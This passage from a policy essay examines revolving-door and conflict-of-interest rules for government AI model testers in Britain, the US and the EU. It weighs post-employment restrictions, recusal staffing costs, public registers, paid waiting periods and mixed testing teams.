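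But that rule is very hard to enforce. Suppose she knows that CAISI's testers usually give up on a safeguard after 500 attempts. She isn't allowed to tell her new employer this, but she can recommend that the lab run 1,000 attempts in its own tests, and nobody could show whether she got the number from CAISI or from general experience.

### The British rules and the end of ACOBA

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require some people leaving government to get approval for their next job. They cover former ministers, special advisers and civil servants. For a civil servant, relevant questions include whether she has dealt with the prospective employer or seen its competitors' sensitive information, and an AISI tester could easily have done both. The government can attach conditions or ask her to wait up to two years before starting the job.

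Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. Two of its last letters concerned men moving to Anthropic. One had launched AISI, but neither had worked there.

Liam Booth-Smith, formerly chief of staff to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, took a job in Anthropic's external affairs team. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) found little risk that the job was a reward, because he had answered an advertisement and his only contact with the company in office was a 2023 meeting at which he said nothing. The committee worried more about his contacts and his knowledge of government. For two years from his last day in office, he was not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, engage with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government work. He also couldn't advise on any policy he had been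 specifically involved in.

Sunak became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and said he would give his pay to charity. As prime minister he had announced AISI's creation and hosted the 2023 AI summit. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on his appointment limited him to advice on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, and barred him from initiating contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf. It accepted that much of his information was out of date after 14 months out of office, but thought it hard to show that all of it was.

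These conditions cover more of a person's work inside a company than the American rules do, because they restrict some advice that would never reach the government. But they have much less legal force. ACOBA could not punish anyone, and its letters describe following the rules as the applicant's personal responsibility. Both men left office in July 2024, so their two-year conditions ended in July 2026, except for the ban on using privileged information, which had no end date.

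These conditions would suit an AISI tester badly if copied unchanged, because a ban on lobbying would rarely affect someone hired to test models. Her department could more usefully bar her for a year from helping her new employer prepare for AISI's tests or working on a product that competes with an unreleased model she has seen.

The government closed ACOBA in October 2025 and split its work between two bodies. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles those of the most senior officials and special advisers. Ministers who seriously break the rules may have to repay their severance money, a penalty that did not exist under ACOBA. The change matters little for most AISI testers, because departments still decide the cases of less senior civil servants, as they did before. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office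 in July 2026 probably affected them more, because it changed which department decides their cases.

### AISI's and the EU AI Office's own rules

AISI does not appear to have published a policy on the shares its testers hold or on when testers must recuse themselves. Its staff are still bound by the Civil Service Management Code, which requires civil servants to declare shares whose value they could raise through their official position, and to follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them. AISI could therefore tell a former DeepMind researcher to sell her Alphabet shares, or keep her away from Google's models until she did. Outsiders can't tell whether it does either, or whether it would accept a fixed-price arrangement like Ian Hogarth's.

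Staff at the EU AI Office come under the EU's Staff Regulations, which are stricter about later jobs. Staff must report any new occupation they plan to take up within two years of leaving. If it relates to their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests, the Commission can impose conditions or forbid it. A tester who wanted to leave Brussels for Anthropic could face a refusal that American law wouldn't allow. The AI Office already struggles to hire, so the Commission has a reason to use this power sparingly. The regulations also bar current staff from handling matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence.

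### What restrictions achieve

In *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, Law and Long studied American state laws that limit the jobs utility commissioners can take after leaving office. They found that commissioners in states with these laws were less likely to go on to work for the industry, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

This trade-off would be harder on an AI institute than on a utility commission, because the institute has fewer experts to choose from. The comparison between states with and without such laws isn't conclusive, since the two groups may differ in other ways. A state that has just had a scandal, for example, might both pass a law and start choosing outsiders as commissioners.

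Federal pay records suggest that some officials will give up pay to avoid even mild restrictions. The cooling-off year applies only above a pay threshold, so an official can avoid it by earning slightly less. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found an unusually large number of federal salaries just below the threshold. The pattern was strongest at agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries. They estimate that about a third of regulators at these agencies responded to the threshold, giving up roughly 5% of their potential pay.

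Those officials accepted lower pay to avoid a one-year limit on contacting their old agency, even though the limit left them free to take any job. A ban on joining a lab would presumably deter many more people. The study also shows that a sharp threshold invites avoidance. CAISI could prevent this by basing its own restrictions on what a person had tested, because a tester who had seen a competitor's model couldn't escape the restrictions by taking a small pay cut.

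### A staffing example

Recusal reduces the number of people available for testing even if it deters nobody. For example, an institute with 20 evaluators might have to keep six of them out of one lab's tests, leaving 14. If the lab offers its new model for 14 days and a full evaluation needs 16 people for that whole time, the remaining 14 would need 16 days. The institute would have to ask for two more days or drop one-eighth of the testing.

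The six recused evaluators may not be spread evenly across specialties. Suppose five of the 20 evaluators are cyber specialists. If recusals were random, there would be about a 13% probability of losing at least three of the five, leaving two or fewer to test the most dangerous capability of the lab's models. The real probability could be higher, because an institute that needs cyber testers may have hired several from the same lab.

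The number of evaluators recused also depends on how long each recusal lasts. If the institute hires two people a year from the lab and they all stay for at least three years, a one-year rule keeps two of them recused at any time and a three-year rule keeps six. Hiring from several labs helps, because people who can't test one company's model can work on another's. The institute in the example would find it much harder to staff its tests if all 20 evaluators had come from the same lab.

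### Registers, shares and cooling-off periods

Several current proposals would go beyond these rules. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose theirs. The proposal is mainly about private auditors, though governments could apply the same rules to their own testers. Some of the researchers work for organizations that test AI models, so they may benefit from more demand for audits, but the restrictions would also apply to them.

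A public register would let journalists and other labs check whether a tester had a stake in a result. It would also give hostile intelligence services a list of people who know how to get weapons instructions out of AI models, along with details of their finances. AISI employs former intelligence staff, who may have particular reason to object. AISI could instead name only its leaders and publish totals for everyone else, such as how many testers hold shares in each lab and how many are recused. The totals would be less useful for checking a particular report but much safer for the testers who wrote it.

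Cooling-off periods for recruits would keep away the people with the newest knowledge. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that recent lab employees could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. For example, a former Anthropic engineer might set up the tools for testing an Anthropic model but have no say in the conclusions. But the official leader could become a front for the subcontractor who understands the model. The researchers reply that this can happen under any rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Signing makes lead auditors answerable for the report but doesn't give them the expertise to challenge the subcontractor.

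### Paid waiting periods

A government could also pay departing testers to wait before joining a lab. Six months at AISI's top technical salary costs £72,500, so paying ten testers a year to wait that long would cost £725,000, or about 1% of the institute's annual budget of roughly £66 million. Most of what a tester knew about a competitor's unreleased model would be out of date by the end of the wait.

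A six-month wait would do much less about leniency. A tester who could have moved from AISI's top salary to $422,000 at a lab would lose about $113,500 during the wait, but she could still take the job afterwards. In the earlier example, where going easy on a lab raised her chance of a $900,000 gain by five percentage points, her expected gain from leniency would fall only from $45,000 to about $39,000. A much longer wait would reduce the temptation further, but her skills would suffer in a field that changes this fast, and the institute would find it harder to recruit her.

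### Mixed teams

An institute could keep using former lab staff by pairing each of them with a tester who has no ties to the lab. That tester would decide when to stop testing and how to word the findings. The American rules already allow this, because an agency considering a waiver can adjust the employee's duties to reduce doubts about her impartiality.

The person without ties may know less, however. If a former Anthropic researcher says a strange result is harmless, a colleague who has never trained a model may feel unable to argue. Someone from a competing lab could argue, but might have a reason to be too harsh. CAISI may also have too few people to pair up. Even so, pairing is probably the most practical of the proposals for AISI, which has about 100 technical staff and could try it on a few evaluations without new legislation.

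### A statutory ban in Britain

After Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic, the campaigner Tom Darling called for a British law in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. It would impose a cooling-off period on anyone who moves from policymaking into the companies they were supposed to regulate and design policy around. Unlike ACOBA's advice, a statute could carry penalties, and officials would not have to negotiate conditions case by case.

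Such a law might not cover the people who test models, since AISI isn't a regulator and most of its testers don't make policy. If Parliament widened it to include them, a researcher who had spent two years testing one lab's models would face the same wait as a colleague who had never tested them. Applicants to AISI would know they couldn't go straight to a lab afterwards, and some would join a lab first. A narrower law could bar testers from joining a company for six months if they had recently tested its model or a direct competitor's unreleased model. But there are so few frontier developers that even this might cover nearly every lab that would want to hire them.
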